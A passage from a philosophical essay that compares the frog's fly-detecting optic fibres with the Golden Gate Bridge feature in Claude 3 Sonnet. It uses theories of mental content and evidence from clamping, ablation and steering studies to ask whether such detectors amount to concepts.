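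5. *What can the system infer with it?* The plain thermostat and the parrot can infer nothing, and Dennett's enriched thermostat can infer a good deal. No result here shows a pigeon drawing a conclusion from the presence of a tree, but the experiments gave the birds little opportunity to do so. An experimenter could reward pecking at water only when there is also a tree in the picture, and a bird that learned this would be combining two classifications. Brandom would call even that a compound label until the bird did something further with the result.

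## The frog's fly detector

The pigeon experiments showed what the birds could sort, but not which brain state did the sorting. Research on frogs started with the activity of nerve cells. In *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain*, Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues (1959) recorded from single fibres of the optic nerve, which connects the eye to the brain, and looked for what made each one fire. One kind of fibre fired so strongly for small moving things that it became philosophers' favourite example of a detector.

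### What excites the fibres

A frog hunts by sight. It will leap at anything the size of an insect or worm that moves like one, including a bit of dangled meat, and it will starve among food that doesn't move. Earlier physiologists had studied its eye with small spots of light and sorted the fibres by whether they fired when the spot came on, when it went off, or both. Lettvin and colleagues thought this could be misleading because a spot also has a size, an edge and a curvature, and the fibre might be responding to any of these.

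The experimenters laid a frog on a cork platform with one eye facing the inside of a grey aluminium hemisphere, 14 inches across. Magnets held small objects against the inner surface, and the experimenters moved them with a larger magnet outside. An electrode in the optic nerve, or in the part of the brain where the nerve ends, recorded the response.

The fibres fell into four main kinds. The widths below are angles at the frog's eye, and a fly on the hemisphere spans roughly 1°.

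| Kind of fibre | What excites it | Width of the area it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast detector | A sharp edge, lighter or darker than the background, that moves into the area, even if it then stops | About 2° |
| Convexity detector | A small dark object with a curved outline that moves against the background | About 7° in one example |
| Moving-edge detector | Any visible edge, but only while it moves | About 12° |
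| Dimming detector | A drop in the light | About 15° |

The philosophical dispute concerns the convexity detectors. Such a fibre fires when an object no more than 3° wide passes through its area. If the object stops there, the fibre keeps firing for a long time, but a tenth of a second of darkness permanently ends the response. Straight edges have no effect, so a dark square 8° wide entering a 7° area triggers the fibre only if it enters corner first. The fibre responds better to jerky movement than to smooth movement. Dimming the light 300-fold changes the response little, and how much darker the object is than its background hardly matters if its outline is sharp.

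In one test the experimenters waved a colour photograph of flowers and grass, as a frog would see them, about seven inches from the eye. The fibre did not respond. It responded strongly when they moved a fly-sized object across the photograph, but not when they fixed the object to the photograph and moved both together. The fibre therefore distinguishes an insect moving against its background from movement of the whole scene.

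Lettvin and colleagues were tempted to call these fibres "bug perceivers". The official names are more cautious, but they also describe each kind of fibre by the quality that excites it most. Interpretability researchers use much the same method when they label a feature from the texts that activate it most strongly. But a plain black disc, which is not a bug, excites a convexity detector very well. Either the fibre misrepresents the disc as a bug or "bug" is the wrong label, and further recording from the fibre cannot settle which.

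### Flies and lead pellets

Philosophers usually illustrate the question with BBs, the small round pellets that air guns fire. Allen's *A Tale of Two Froggies* reports that frogs flick out their tongues at BBs as readily as at flies. Suppose that the same signal passes from eye to brain in both cases. If the signal means that there is a fly, the frog has made a mistake about the pellet, but if it means that there is something small, dark and moving, the frog is right and just unlucky that the pellet isn't food.

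This is the disjunction problem, with a pellet in place of the fox that triggers the "dog" state. It is hardest for the simplest causal theory of content, on which a state represents flies if and only if a fly causes it every time it occurs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) explains that a single exception then changes the content, so the theory does not allow for misrepresentation. Fodor's answer about the fox is called asymmetric dependence, and he published a first version of it in 1987, according to the encyclopedia.

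Allen describes how this applies to the frog. The signal means "fly" because pellets would not set it off if flies did not, but flies would still set it off if pellets did not.

The response to pellets, though, probably does not depend on the response to flies. If all flies were paler than their surroundings, they would have almost no effect on convexity detectors, which barely respond to objects lighter than the background. Dark pellets would still excite the detectors as before. Both responses seem to depend on the response to small, dark, moving things, without which neither flies nor pellets would have any effect. The best candidate for the content under Fodor's conditions is therefore "small, dark, moving thing", and the frog that swallows a pellet has made no mistake. Anyone who defends "fly" as the content would have to explain why pale flies are the wrong case to consider.

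### Content from function

Other philosophers turn to biology for a standard of error. Most of them favour the view that a bodily part's function is whatever earlier parts of that type did that led natural selection to preserve them. Some think learning can confer functions too. A part can fail to perform its function. A damaged pineal gland, for example, still has the function of secreting melatonin even if it can't secrete any. If a state's content depends on functions, the state can fail in a similar way, and its failures are misrepresentations.

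Dretske took his simplest natural case from marine bacteria that carry tiny magnets. Magnetic north pulls them downwards, away from the oxygen-rich water near the surface, and a bar magnet nearby can draw them upwards to their deaths. This looks like a mistake about where the safe mud lies, but the magnets indicate the safe mud only by indicating the direction of the local magnetic field, which they did correctly. The magnets' history seems to fit either function, indicating the safe mud or indicating the direction of the field.

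Fodor raised a similar problem for the frog. Suppose that all the flies in a pond, and nothing else there, are small, dark and moving. A frog that snaps at flies and a frog that snaps at small, dark, moving things then catch the same meals. They leave the same number of offspring, so selection cannot have favoured one over the other. Allen replies that real ponds were never like this. Frogs have surely always snapped now and then at small moving things that did not nourish them, and whether a meal nourishes a frog affects how many offspring it leaves.

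Ruth Millikan looks at the part of the frog that acts on the signal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out her theory in terms of a producer, here the visual system, and a consumer, here the mechanism that shoots out the tongue. The consumer's function is to get food. When it succeeded in the past, and so helped frogs survive, the signal coincided with food. A small, dark, moving thing that was not food would not have helped. The signal therefore means "frog food there, now", and it is in error when a pellet sets it off.

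Karen Neander starts from the producer of the signal, the visual system, and asks what it has the function of responding to, where responding to something means being caused by it to change state. Nothing in a frog's eye is sensitive to nutritional value, and natural selection cannot have favoured a sensitivity that no ancestor possessed. It favoured a sensitivity to visible features, because things with those features were often good to eat. So on her account the signal means roughly "something small, dark and moving there". Manolo Martínez has proposed a third answer, that the signal stands for the natural kind that explains why these features and nourishment so often occur together, so its content is something like "fly".

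The three contents give different verdicts on the same events:

| Event that produces the signal | "Frog food" | "Small, dark, moving thing" | "Fly" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fly passes | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| A small, dark, edible beetle passes | Correct | Correct | Error |
| A pellet passes | Error | Correct | Error |
| A brain-damaged frog snaps at the experimenter's hand | Error | Error | Error |

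The last row describes a real effect. Frogs with damage to the thalamus, a region deep in the brain, try to catch all sorts of unsuitable things, including their own limbs. Neander needs such cases because her theory must allow for some errors, even though it doesn't count the frog's response to the pellet as one.

Each theory has a drawback. Pietroski objects to Millikan's with the example of the kimu, imaginary creatures in whom a mutation produces a brain state that occurs in response to red. They enjoy the state, so they climb a hill every morning to see the sunrise. The mutation spreads only because the climb keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. On Millikan's theory, the brain state means that the place is free of snorf, even if the kimu could not recognise a snorf in front of them and would happily join a crowd of snorf that had a red flag. Millikan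 accepts this conclusion. Neander can say that the state means "red", which fits what the kimu do. But her theory covers only perception. Tomorrow cannot cause a thought about tomorrow, and it is still unclear how to extend a causal account like hers to concepts.

*No Evidential Test for Naturalistic Theories of Content* (2026) gives two reasons to doubt that biology can decide between them. First, biologists do not describe such cells consistently. Papers on a single type of cell in the moth's ear connect it variously with bats' echolocation calls, ultrasound and the risk of predation by bats. Second, Neander's appeal to research on toads is circular. Biologists explain the toad's behaviour with cells that are sensitive to worm-like shapes, and she concludes that the cells represent worm-like shapes and not prey. To reach that conclusion, she has to assume that a state can represent only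 what it is causally sensitive to, which is part of the theory she wants to support.

The detector objection does not depend on which of the three contents is right. In each case, the frog's signal has content that can be false.

### From the eye to the strike

Lettvin and colleagues recorded from frogs that were lying still, so they learned little about how the animal uses the signal. Jörg-Peter Ewert studied this in toads by moving a small dark stripe around a toad and counting how often it turned towards the stripe. When the stripe moved lengthwise, like a crawling worm, the toad turned to catch it, but when the stripe moved crosswise, the toad mostly ignored it. The stripe's size, darkness and speed were the same in both conditions, so the toad must have been responding to the stripe's orientation relative to its direction of movement.

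Certain cells in the toad's tectum, the part of the midbrain where the optic nerve ends, share this preference for worm-like movement. Ewert's *Neural correlates of key stimulus and releasing mechanism* describes three types of tectal cell whose branches spread through three layers, where three types of retinal cell deliver their signals. The tectal cells' axons run down to the lower brain and spinal cord, which control movement. The philosophers' story, in which one fibre in the eye fires and the tongue shoots out, therefore leaves out most of the mechanism. If anything in a toad stands for prey, it is more likely to be a state of the tectum than the firing of one kind of fibre.

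Ewert also passed a weak electric current into the tectum. The toad turned as if towards prey, and sometimes snapped, although there was nothing to catch. The direction of the turn depended on where in the tectum the electrode was. This fits the anatomy that Lettvin and colleagues found in frogs, where each kind of fibre ends in its own sheet of the tectum, each sheet forms a map of the retina, and the four maps are aligned. Stimulating one place on the map makes the animal move as if prey were at the matching place in its visual field, which is the animal counterpart of steering a language model.

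The map also helps explain a famous experiment in which frogs made errors. In the 1940s the neurobiologist Roger Sperry cut the optic nerves of frogs, turned the eyes through 180 degrees and waited for the nerves to grow back. The frogs recovered their sight but struck in the wrong direction. If the lure was above them they struck downwards, and they kept doing so for as long as Sperry tested them. Lettvin and colleagues later cut one optic nerve in each of a few frogs, without turning the eye, and recorded from the brain about three months after the cut. The fibres had returned to their original places on the map, and the four sheets had re-formed in their original order. So in Sperry's frogs each part of the retina presumably regained its old connections, although it now faced the opposite way.

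Millikan and Neander disagree about whether the frog misrepresents the pellet, but they should agree that these frogs misrepresent the lure. On both theories, the signal represents where something is as well as what it is. When the lure is above and the frog strikes downwards, there is neither food nor anything small, dark and moving at the place the signal represents. These frogs are therefore a better example of misrepresentation than the pellet, because the example works whichever theory is right.

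### What the frog lacks

The prey signal is selective, controls behaviour and can be false, and an experimenter can produce the behaviour by stimulating the tectum. Most philosophers would still deny that the frog has a concept of a fly. Artiga, who disagrees, writes in *Strong Liberal Representationalism* that many deny even that such a state is a representation. Millikan, whose theory does include such states, has called them representations only "in the way zero is a number". If the frog has no concept, then selectivity, causal use, steering and the possibility of error are not enough, even together, to show that a feature in a language model is a concept.

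One suggestion is that a concept has a wider range of uses than a detector. Artiga contrasts a detector with the belief that it rained yesterday. A person can form that belief from puddles, the sound of rain or what somebody said, and it can lead to further beliefs about the week's weather or to taking an umbrella. The frog's prey signal comes from the eye and leads to the strike. But more uses would not be enough. If a mutation also connected the signal to the frog's voice, so that it croaked at every insect, the frog would have two reflexes instead of one. The uses of a belief depend on what else the person believes and wants.

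Another is correction. Sperry's frogs missed every time and did not adjust. People also have perceptions they cannot correct. Two equal lines in an illusion still look unequal after someone has measured them, but that person believes they are equal and can act on that belief. The frogs gave no sign of a second state that disagreed with the first. These animals do learn something about prey, since a toad will often refuse bees after one has stung it. But this is correction by results, as with the pigeons' food, and does not require the toad to notice that it had misjudged the bee.

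The last is combination. The signal has some structure, since the same kind of signal can occur at many places on the map, and each place means a different location. But there is no evidence that it can combine with anything except a location. Allen illustrates this with the word "or". A person who believes that a thing is food or a pellet, and learns that it isn't food, can conclude that it is a pellet. Philosophers debate whether the frog's signal means "food" or "food or pellet", but the "or" is part of their description of the frog and corresponds to nothing in the frog's brain. They give the signal no role in such reasoning, only in producing the flick of the tongue.

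The ability to combine the signal with other information seems to matter most. A frog that could combine "bug there" with "the last three things there were pellets" would have a new use for the signal and a reason to distrust it. Having extra reflexes or learning from being stung would not in itself give the frog this ability.

### The case for the frog

Artiga argues that many detectors are genuine representations. He claims that they can misrepresent, and that crediting them with content helps to explain behaviour and guide research. His main example is a cricket cell known as AN2. Ultrasound from hunting bats excites AN2, which makes the cricket steer away. Crickets evolved this response because AN2's activity went along with the presence of bats, and crickets in which it led to steering survived. What the cell indicates therefore helps to explain why it has this effect. Dretske reserved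 that explanatory role for states that acquired their effects through learning.

Dretske made the restriction because he thought natural selection explains why a trait is common in a population, but not why an individual has it. If Clyde only goes out with redheads, that explains why his girlfriends have red hair, but not why Doris, his latest girlfriend, has it. Artiga answers that philosophers have largely abandoned this view of selection. If he is right, we can't deny that the frog's signal has content just because evolution wired it in advance.

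This is an argument about representation, and anyone who claims that the frog has a concept must show more. The most promising evidence is in the recordings. Lettvin and colleagues thought that the fibres' operations were more like perception than sensation, because a convexity detector responds to the same feature despite changes in brightness, contrast and the movement of the background. Treating varied stimuli as the same is part of having a concept. An informational atomist like Fodor also cannot object that the signal has no inferential connections to other representations, since on that view content does not depend on them.

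Even so, Fodor's view does not imply that the frog has a concept of a fly. He holds that someone with a concept can think about the thing as such, in thoughts of many kinds, and the frog's signal appears in only one kind. The defender's best case therefore supports a weaker claim, that a simple detector can have content and be wrong. This claim is still important against a critic of language models who assumes that a mere detector represents nothing.

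### The five questions

1. *What exactly makes it fire?* For the convexity detector the answer is unusually precise: a small dark object with a curved outline, moving against its background. "Bug" fits less well in both directions. The fibre barely responds to an insect paler than its surroundings, and some fibres fail to respond to movement in one particular direction, so sensitivity to insects is imperfect. Specificity depends on the surroundings. It may be high beside a pond, but it was very low inside the aluminium hemisphere, where many of the objects were discs and strips.

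2. *Does the system normally use it?* The toad experiments make it very likely that the tectum's response to prey controls the strike. Ewert's current produced the movements without prey, and the damaged frogs that snapped at hands had lost part of what normally keeps the strike selective. Neither finding isolates the convexity detectors. An experimenter would have to silence those fibres alone, leave the other kinds working and see whether the frog still caught flies.

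3. *For how many purposes?* Catching prey, which involves turning as well as striking. The rest of the frog's life runs largely on other information. It escapes by leaping to where it is darker, and it finds its mates by sound and touch.

4. *Can it be mistaken, and can anything correct it?* On the function-based theories it can be mistaken, and Sperry's frogs are the clearest case. Their misses did not correct them. A frog does not need to have learned anything for these errors to count, because the standard comes from what the signal did for its ancestors.

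5. *What can the system infer with it?* Nothing in these experiments requires an inference. A frog can remember a moving thing, but only while the thing stays in view and nothing distracts it. One could let an insect walk behind a leaf and see whether the frog turns to the far edge before the insect comes out. Even success might reflect a built-in habit of following movement, so the experimenter would also have to change what usually happens behind the leaf and see whether the frog changed its expectation.

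## The Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet

The Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet responds to photographs of the bridge and to sentences about it in Greek and Korean. These inputs look nothing alike, whereas a frog's convexity detector responds to how a thing looks. Beckmann and Queloz also use the feature as their main example of something like a concept in a language model. For both reasons, it is a good test of the detector objection.

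The Golden Gate Bridge feature is labeled 34M/31164353 because it is number 31,164,353 in the largest of the three SAEs that Templeton and colleagues described in May 2024. The SAEs had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. All three split the activity of the same layer of the same model into features, but they split it differently. The smallest has one "San Francisco" feature, the middle one has two, and the largest has eleven, which are more specific. Whether the bridge gets its own feature therefore depends partly on how large an SAE the researchers train.

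Whether an SAE has a feature for something also depends on how often people write about it. Templeton and colleagues estimate that if something comes up once in a billion tokens, an SAE needs roughly a billion working features to have one for it. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, yet the largest SAE had features for only about 60% of them. The SAE may have missed the other features, or the model may pick out a borough by combining broader features, much as "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together pick out New York City. If the model combines features this way, it can think about a borough (if it thinks at all) without having a feature for it.

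### Strong and weak firing

Nearly all the texts that most strongly activate the bridge feature refer to the bridge. Templeton and colleagues checked whether the feature responded only to the English name by giving the model the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge in several other languages, including Chinese, Japanese, Russian and Vietnamese, with any English in brackets removed. The bridge feature had the highest average activation of all features on every sentence.

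The researchers also showed the model a photograph of the bridge. Some features respond to almost any picture, so they first discarded those that also fired on a picture of Taylor Swift. The bridge feature was the most active of those that remained. The next most active were two features for places and phone numbers in San Francisco, followed by one for landmarks and nature trails. The SAE had trained only on activity from text, so it could not have learned which pictures go with which words. The model itself must have been using much the same direction for the bridge in pictures and in text.

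The layers before the bridge feature group a photograph of the bridge with a Greek sentence about it. Vokey and Tangen's painting classifier could not do this, because no weighted sum of raw inputs would group the two.

Other features also respond to the bridge. On the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the four most active features after this one were one for the word "bridge" in several languages, one for phrases containing "Golden Gate", one for "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges, and one for landmarks such as Machu Picchu.

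The feature's weak activations are harder to interpret. Claude 3 Opus graded activations from 0, for a text unrelated to the bridge, to 3, for a text in which the highlighted words clearly matched the label. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a forum post, points out that most activations are weak and that the median one comes from a text Opus graded 0. The post estimates by eye from the published graph that under 10% of activations fit the label.

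One reply in the discussion below the post is that weak activations matter less because removing them damages the model's predictions less than removing strong ones. Templeton and colleagues also observe that rounding weak activations down to zero doesn't make the reconstruction much worse. If weak activity has little effect on the later layers, it is fair to judge the feature by its strong activity. The label then applies only to activity above some threshold, and the right threshold depends on how the later layers respond, which a graph of grades cannot show.

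Whether the feature is correct to fire weakly on another San Francisco landmark, such as Alcatraz, also depends on why it does so. Templeton and colleagues suggest that the strength might reflect how confident the model is that the bridge is present, or how closely the subject is related to the bridge. It might also reflect interference from overlapping directions, a fault in the SAE or a slightly wrong label. If weak activity means "possibly the bridge", then firing on Alcatraz is a mistake. If it means "something related to the bridge", the same firing is correct, and if it is interference, the firing has no meaning.

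Some cells in the human brain behave similarly. In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) recorded from eight epilepsy patients who had electrodes implanted to locate the source of their seizures. One cell fired for photographs of the actress Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her dressed as Catwoman and her written name. Of 132 recorded units that responded to at least one picture, eight responded to one individual and to that individual's name but to no other name. In later recordings, reported in *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep*, 86 of 314 selective units responded to both a picture and the matching name. Such cells are not perfectly specific either. According to *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition*, a cell known for responding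 to Jennifer Aniston also fired for her co-star Lisa Kudrow. One of the 2005 patients mistook the Baha'i Temple for the Sydney Opera House, and a small group of cells fired for pictures of both and for the words "Sydney Opera". The buildings' similar shapes might explain this, but so might the patient's belief about which building was pictured. Quian Quiroga and colleagues add that people who have lost parts of the brain region where these cells were recorded, on both sides, can generally still perceive pictures, so the cells probably have more to do with memory than with seeing, which their selective firing alone does not reveal.

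### Clamping

Templeton and colleagues tested what the bridge feature does by clamping it, which means fixing its value while the model runs. Clamping takes four steps on each token.

1. The SAE computes its features from the model's activity $\mathbf{x}$ and rebuilds the activity as $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$. The researchers keep the part that the SAE failed to capture, $\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}$.
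2. They replace the value of the chosen feature $i$ with a fixed number $c$ and leave every other feature as it was.
3. They rebuild the activity from the altered features and add back the part that the SAE had missed.
4. The model's later layers run on the result as they normally would.

The researchers do this on every token, in the user's question as well as in the model's answer. Everything except the chosen feature cancels out, so the new activity is

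$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + \big(c - f_i(\mathbf{x})\big)\,\mathbf{W}^{dec}_{i}$$

*Scaling Monosemanticity* clamps the bridge feature to $c = 10m$, where $m$ is the highest value the feature reached on the SAE's training data. If a token has nothing to do with the bridge, $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ is 0 and clamping adds $10m$ times the feature's direction. If the feature is already at $m$, clamping adds $9m$ times that direction. The feature's value is $10m$ either way, so it carries no information about whether the bridge is present while the clamp is on.

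Without the clamp, the model answered a question about its physical form by saying it had none because it was an AI. With the clamp, it answered "I am the Golden Gate Bridge" and described its orange colour, towers and suspension cables. Anthropic reported that the clamped model brought up the bridge in answer to almost any question.

In the same week, Anthropic put the clamped model online for 24 hours under the name Golden Gate Claude. According to the company, if asked how to spend $10, the model would recommend driving across the bridge and paying the toll. If asked for a love story, it would write about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day. Anthropic had changed only the model's internal activity, without extra training or a hidden instruction to play a bridge.

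*Interpreting LLMs by Anthropic* (2024), a blog post from the UCSF NeuroAI Lab, describes giving a language model examples of the clamped model's answers, framed as an interview between a neurologist and a patient with dementia. The language model's report listed confabulation and perseveration (getting stuck on one subject) and noted intact grammar and fluency. The diagnosis is no surprise, since the prompt had already mentioned dementia, but the description fits the clamped model, which could still write well and kept returning to one subject.

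Templeton and colleagues found that clamping a feature typically has interesting effects only at values the feature never reaches naturally. At around 100 times the feature's natural maximum, the model usually produces nonsense, such as a single token repeated indefinitely. They suspect that high values are necessary because a feature normally fires together with related ones, whereas clamping changes it alone. Clamping the bridge feature to ten times its natural maximum, with the features that usually accompany it inactive, therefore puts the model in a state that ordinary text would not produce.

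### Beckmann and Queloz's argument

Beckmann and Queloz start from the idea that understanding something means grasping how its parts or aspects are connected. A concept provides a basic part of this understanding by grouping together different appearances of one thing. Someone who has the concept of the Golden Gate Bridge can recognise it as San Francisco's most famous landmark, as the orange bridge across the strait or as the shape in a photograph, and can apply what they learn from one to the others. Grouping these appearances would also help a language model predict text, because what comes next in a text about the bridge depends on the bridge, however the writer has described it.

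Beckmann and Queloz start from the fact that the feature responds to many different descriptions of the bridge, which could also be true of a feature for bridges or for famous landmarks. But it activates most strongly only when this particular bridge comes up, which rules out those broader labels. Amplifying the feature, a form of steering, changes what the model writes, so the feature affects the output and doesn't merely accompany mentions of the bridge. They conclude that the model has a functional analogue of a concept, a single internal state that unifies varied inputs and that the model uses to produce its output.

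They also consider the demand that concepts have correct and incorrect uses. The clamped model misapplies the bridge's name when it uses it for itself. On one view they discuss, the demand is met if other people can assess the use as wrong. On another, the state must have the function of representing the bridge, and they cite an argument that training can give internal states functions because it selects them for their effects. Dretske and Millikan give the same kind of reply for rats and frogs.

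The most impressive part of the argument is that the feature unifies different kinds of input. The frog's detector receives only one kind, and Herrnstein's pigeons sorted only photographs. But unification alone just gives a system more ways to arrive at a state. Dennett's enriched thermostat needed new ways to use its state as well as new ways to detect the cold, and Brandom's "grivey" wand would still be only a detector if it also worked on photographs and in Greek. The argument therefore depends mostly on the claim that the model *uses* the feature, and the evidence for that claim comes from clamping.

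### Does clamping show that the model uses the feature?

A critic can point out that the intervention was unnaturally strong. At normal strength, hundreds of other features are also active, and their effects may be so much larger that the bridge feature makes no difference. An intervention can even work through a pathway that the model doesn't otherwise use.

In reply, Templeton and colleagues note that they chose the label by looking only at what activates the feature, and that the effects of clamping then matched the label. If the later layers did not use this direction, clamping the feature should have produced noise or an unrelated subject, and text about the Golden Gate Bridge would have been a remarkable coincidence.

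The researchers also compared features with directions computed from examples. They took seven cases in which steering with a feature had worked. For each, they subtracted the model's activity on one or two contrasting examples from its activity on one or two examples of the subject. In most cases, steering along the resulting direction did not change behaviour as expected. Examples of a subject are therefore not always enough to find a direction that works, but the comparison favours features because the researchers chose cases in which steering with a feature had already worked.

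This reply shows that the later layers connect the feature to the bridge in some way, but it doesn't show how much the connection matters at the feature's natural strength.

Another worry is that clamping might only make bridge-related words more likely. Activity in the middle of the model passes on to the end, where the model scores each possible next word $t$ by how far the final activity lies along that word's own direction $\mathbf{u}_t$. Later layers add to the activity on the way, but the push also reaches the end directly. Leaving aside some rescaling, it changes the score of word $t$ by about

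$$\Delta_t = \big(c - f_i(\mathbf{x})\big)\,\mathbf{u}_t \cdot \mathbf{W}^{dec}_{i}$$

If $\mathbf{u}_t \cdot \mathbf{W}^{dec}_{i}$ is positive for "Golden" and "Bridge", a large enough $c$ will make the model mention the bridge whatever the subject, even if the later layers don't use the feature.

The best evidence against this is that the answers fitted the questions. The model answered a question about physical form with the bridge's colour, towers and cables, and a question about money with the toll. When $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ is 0, the push $\Delta_t$ is the same whatever the user asks, so it can't by itself explain why one answer mentioned the toll and another the cables, and something in the model must have combined the bridge with the question.

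But the word account can explain this too. A language model takes its own earlier words as input as it writes. Once the clamp has made it write "I am the Golden Gate Bridge", the rest of the model can add orange paint and cables from its ordinary knowledge, as it would if a user had typed the same words. In the answer about physical form, the name comes before the properties. Researchers could test this explanation by preventing the clamped model from writing the name and seeing whether orange towers and tolls still appear. They could also release the clamp right after the first mention and check whether the rest of the answer stays the same.

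Steering also worked on the thermostat's strip and on Ewert's toads, so successful steering can't be enough to show that a feature is a concept, even when the result fits the feature's label closely.

Defenders of the bridge feature have a better answer here. A warm finger on the strip always has the same effect, and a current in the toad's brain produces a small set of hunting movements. Clamping the bridge feature, by contrast, changed financial advice, fiction and self-description, each in a way that suited the request. Artiga's mark of a belief was that its effects depend on what else the person believes and wants, and the effect of clamping the feature at a fixed value depended on what else was active in the model. This variety is largely due to the rest of the model, which can write stories and give advice, but on Dennett's view that is where one should look anyway. It remains uncertain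 whether the feature has such varied effects when it isn't clamped at ten times its maximum.

### What ablation would add

Ablation answers a different question from clamping. It sets $c$ to 0, so the new activity is

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} - f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{W}^{dec}_{i}$$

Ablating the feature changes nothing on a text that doesn't activate it, and on a text about the bridge it removes exactly what the feature was contributing at its natural strength. One test would be to ask the model what the orange bridge in San Francisco is called, with and without the feature. If ablation made the right answer much less likely but didn't affect answers about the Brooklyn Bridge, that would be good evidence that the model normally relies on the feature.

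Turning a feature down can mean setting it below zero rather than ablating it. Templeton and colleagues also studied a feature that fires on errors in computer code. When they gave the model a faulty program and clamped this feature to minus five times its maximum, the model predicted the output the program would have produced without the fault. Features never have negative values naturally, so this was another unnatural intervention, in the opposite direction.

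"Scaling Monosemanticity" does report true ablations on other features. In one example, the model had to complete "Fact: The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is". The researchers turned off each active feature in turn, one position at a time, and measured how much this reduced the model's preference for Sacramento, the right answer, over Albany. The five features with the largest effects were for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. These match the steps a person would take from the player to his team, its city, the state and the state's capital.

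How strongly a feature fired was a poor guide to these effects. The Lakers feature was only the 70th most active across the prompt, and the California feature was the 97th. Only three of the ten most active features were among the ten with the largest effects.

Templeton and colleagues then changed the question to ask for the biggest rival of Bryant's team. The features for Bryant and the Lakers still had large effects, but those for California and Los Angeles now had little effect. The model had used the California feature only when the state mattered. This is much closer to what a concept is supposed to do than a fixed response. They call the example somewhat cherry-picked, and add that for some other prompts the method found no such informative intermediate steps. Still, we would need this kind of evidence to show that the bridge feature is a concept.

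If ablating the bridge feature had no effect, the result could be hard to interpret. The model might normally rely on the feature but manage without it, because at least four other features respond to the bridge's name and some information about the bridge may be in activity the SAE fails to capture. Researchers would then have to remove the related features together. A large effect would be easier to interpret, but it wouldn't refute the detector objection by itself, since removing the strip from a thermostat also has a large effect. The thermostat comparison fits less well with the change from one question to the next in the Bryant example.

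### How well steering works in general

Templeton and colleagues chose the bridge feature because it was easy to interpret, and Anthropic chose it for the demonstration because it worked. Later studies have tested steering on larger sets of features.

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tested 29 features of the same model, all related to social bias or political views. With steering strengths between −5 and 5, the model did about as well as usual on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, but its accuracy fell sharply outside that range. If the post uses the same units as the earlier paper, which it cites for its procedure, the bridge feature's setting of 10 was well outside the range.

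Many effects matched the features' labels, but some features also had side effects. Raising a feature for awareness of gender bias from −5 to 5 increased the model's measured gender bias by 10% and its age bias by 13%. A feature for opposition to abortion shifted answers about immigration by about 22%, while a feature for immigration shifted them by only 4%. Anthropic concludes that there is no inherent reason why the texts that activate a feature should match its effects. But in a small comparison, written instructions had similar side effects, so these are not unique to features.

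AxBench, a benchmark that Wu and colleagues published in 2025, compared steering methods on many subjects. A language model grades each output from 0 to 2 on whether it includes the intended subject, whether it is fluent and whether it follows the user's instruction. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three grades. It is 0 if any grade is 0, so a model that talks about the bridge but ignores the question scores 0. Steering with features scored badly, and asking for the subject in the prompt scored far better.

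Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, argue that researchers had been choosing the wrong features. They give each feature two scores, both based on the 20 words that the feature's direction promotes most, roughly those with the largest $\mathbf{u}_t \cdot \mathbf{W}^{dec}_{i}$. The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating words that are on this list. The output score measures how much the listed words gain in probability when they amplify the feature after the neutral opening "In my experience,".

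Features rarely score high on both measures. In Google's Gemma 2 models, one early-layer feature fires on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 but an output score of almost 0. A very strong push makes the model write "school" over and over, as if the previous word had been "primary". A late-layer feature whose list consists of forms of "hair" has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. A moderate push on this feature produces a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

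Arad and colleagues then left out features with low output scores and repeated the AxBench test on one of the models. The scores at two of its layers were as follows.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting, as AxBench reported it | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| Features, as AxBench reported them | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Features in Arad and colleagues' repeat, none left out | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| The same, only output scores of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

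They describe this as a nearly threefold improvement on AxBench's result. Part of the gain comes from their repeat of the experiment, which scored higher than AxBench's even before they left any features out. Selecting features raised their own starting score by 86% at layer 20 and by 21% at layer 31. Even well-chosen features, however, score about half as well as a plain request.

Research from 2026 also finds that a feature's firing poorly predicts how well it steers. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that choosing the features whose activity correlates best with a behaviour is not the best way to steer a model towards it. *Look Before You Steer* (Khan, Channawar and colleagues, 2026) found that the directions of a feature's neighbours in the SAE partly predict how strong a push the feature needs. In one model, Qwen3-8B, these directions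 predicted only whether a feature responded to steering at all.

This matters for Beckmann and Queloz's argument because the argument relies on one feature that both responds to the bridge and makes the model mention it. The bridge feature seems to do both, but the later studies suggest that this is unusual, so the feature can't be treated as typical of the millions of others. Low scores on both measures are also not enough reason to dismiss a feature. Arad and colleagues found that features in the middle layers often score low on both, and suggest that these play intermediate roles. Their scores measure only particular words in the input and output. A feature that responds to a subject however the writer describes it, and that the model uses for further steps, could score low on both and still be a better candidate for a concept than either the "primary" feature or the "hair" feature.

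### The five questions

1. *What exactly makes it fire?* Strong activity goes with references to the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages and with pictures of it. Weak activity is much less specific. The Wikipedia sentences are only a small check of sensitivity, and *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* suggests a simple larger one, which is to search a body of text for the bridge's name and count how often the feature fires. One rival description is that the feature marks passages in which the bridge is likely to come up *next*, since the model's training rewards prediction. Passages that describe the bridge and then turn to something else would help to separate the two.

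2. *Does the system normally use it?* Probably, but clamping is weak evidence for this. It shows that the later layers can turn strong activity in the feature into text about the bridge. Ablations show that the same model relies on other features at their natural strength, including those for California and the Lakers, and a similar test on the bridge feature would be worth more than another clamped conversation.

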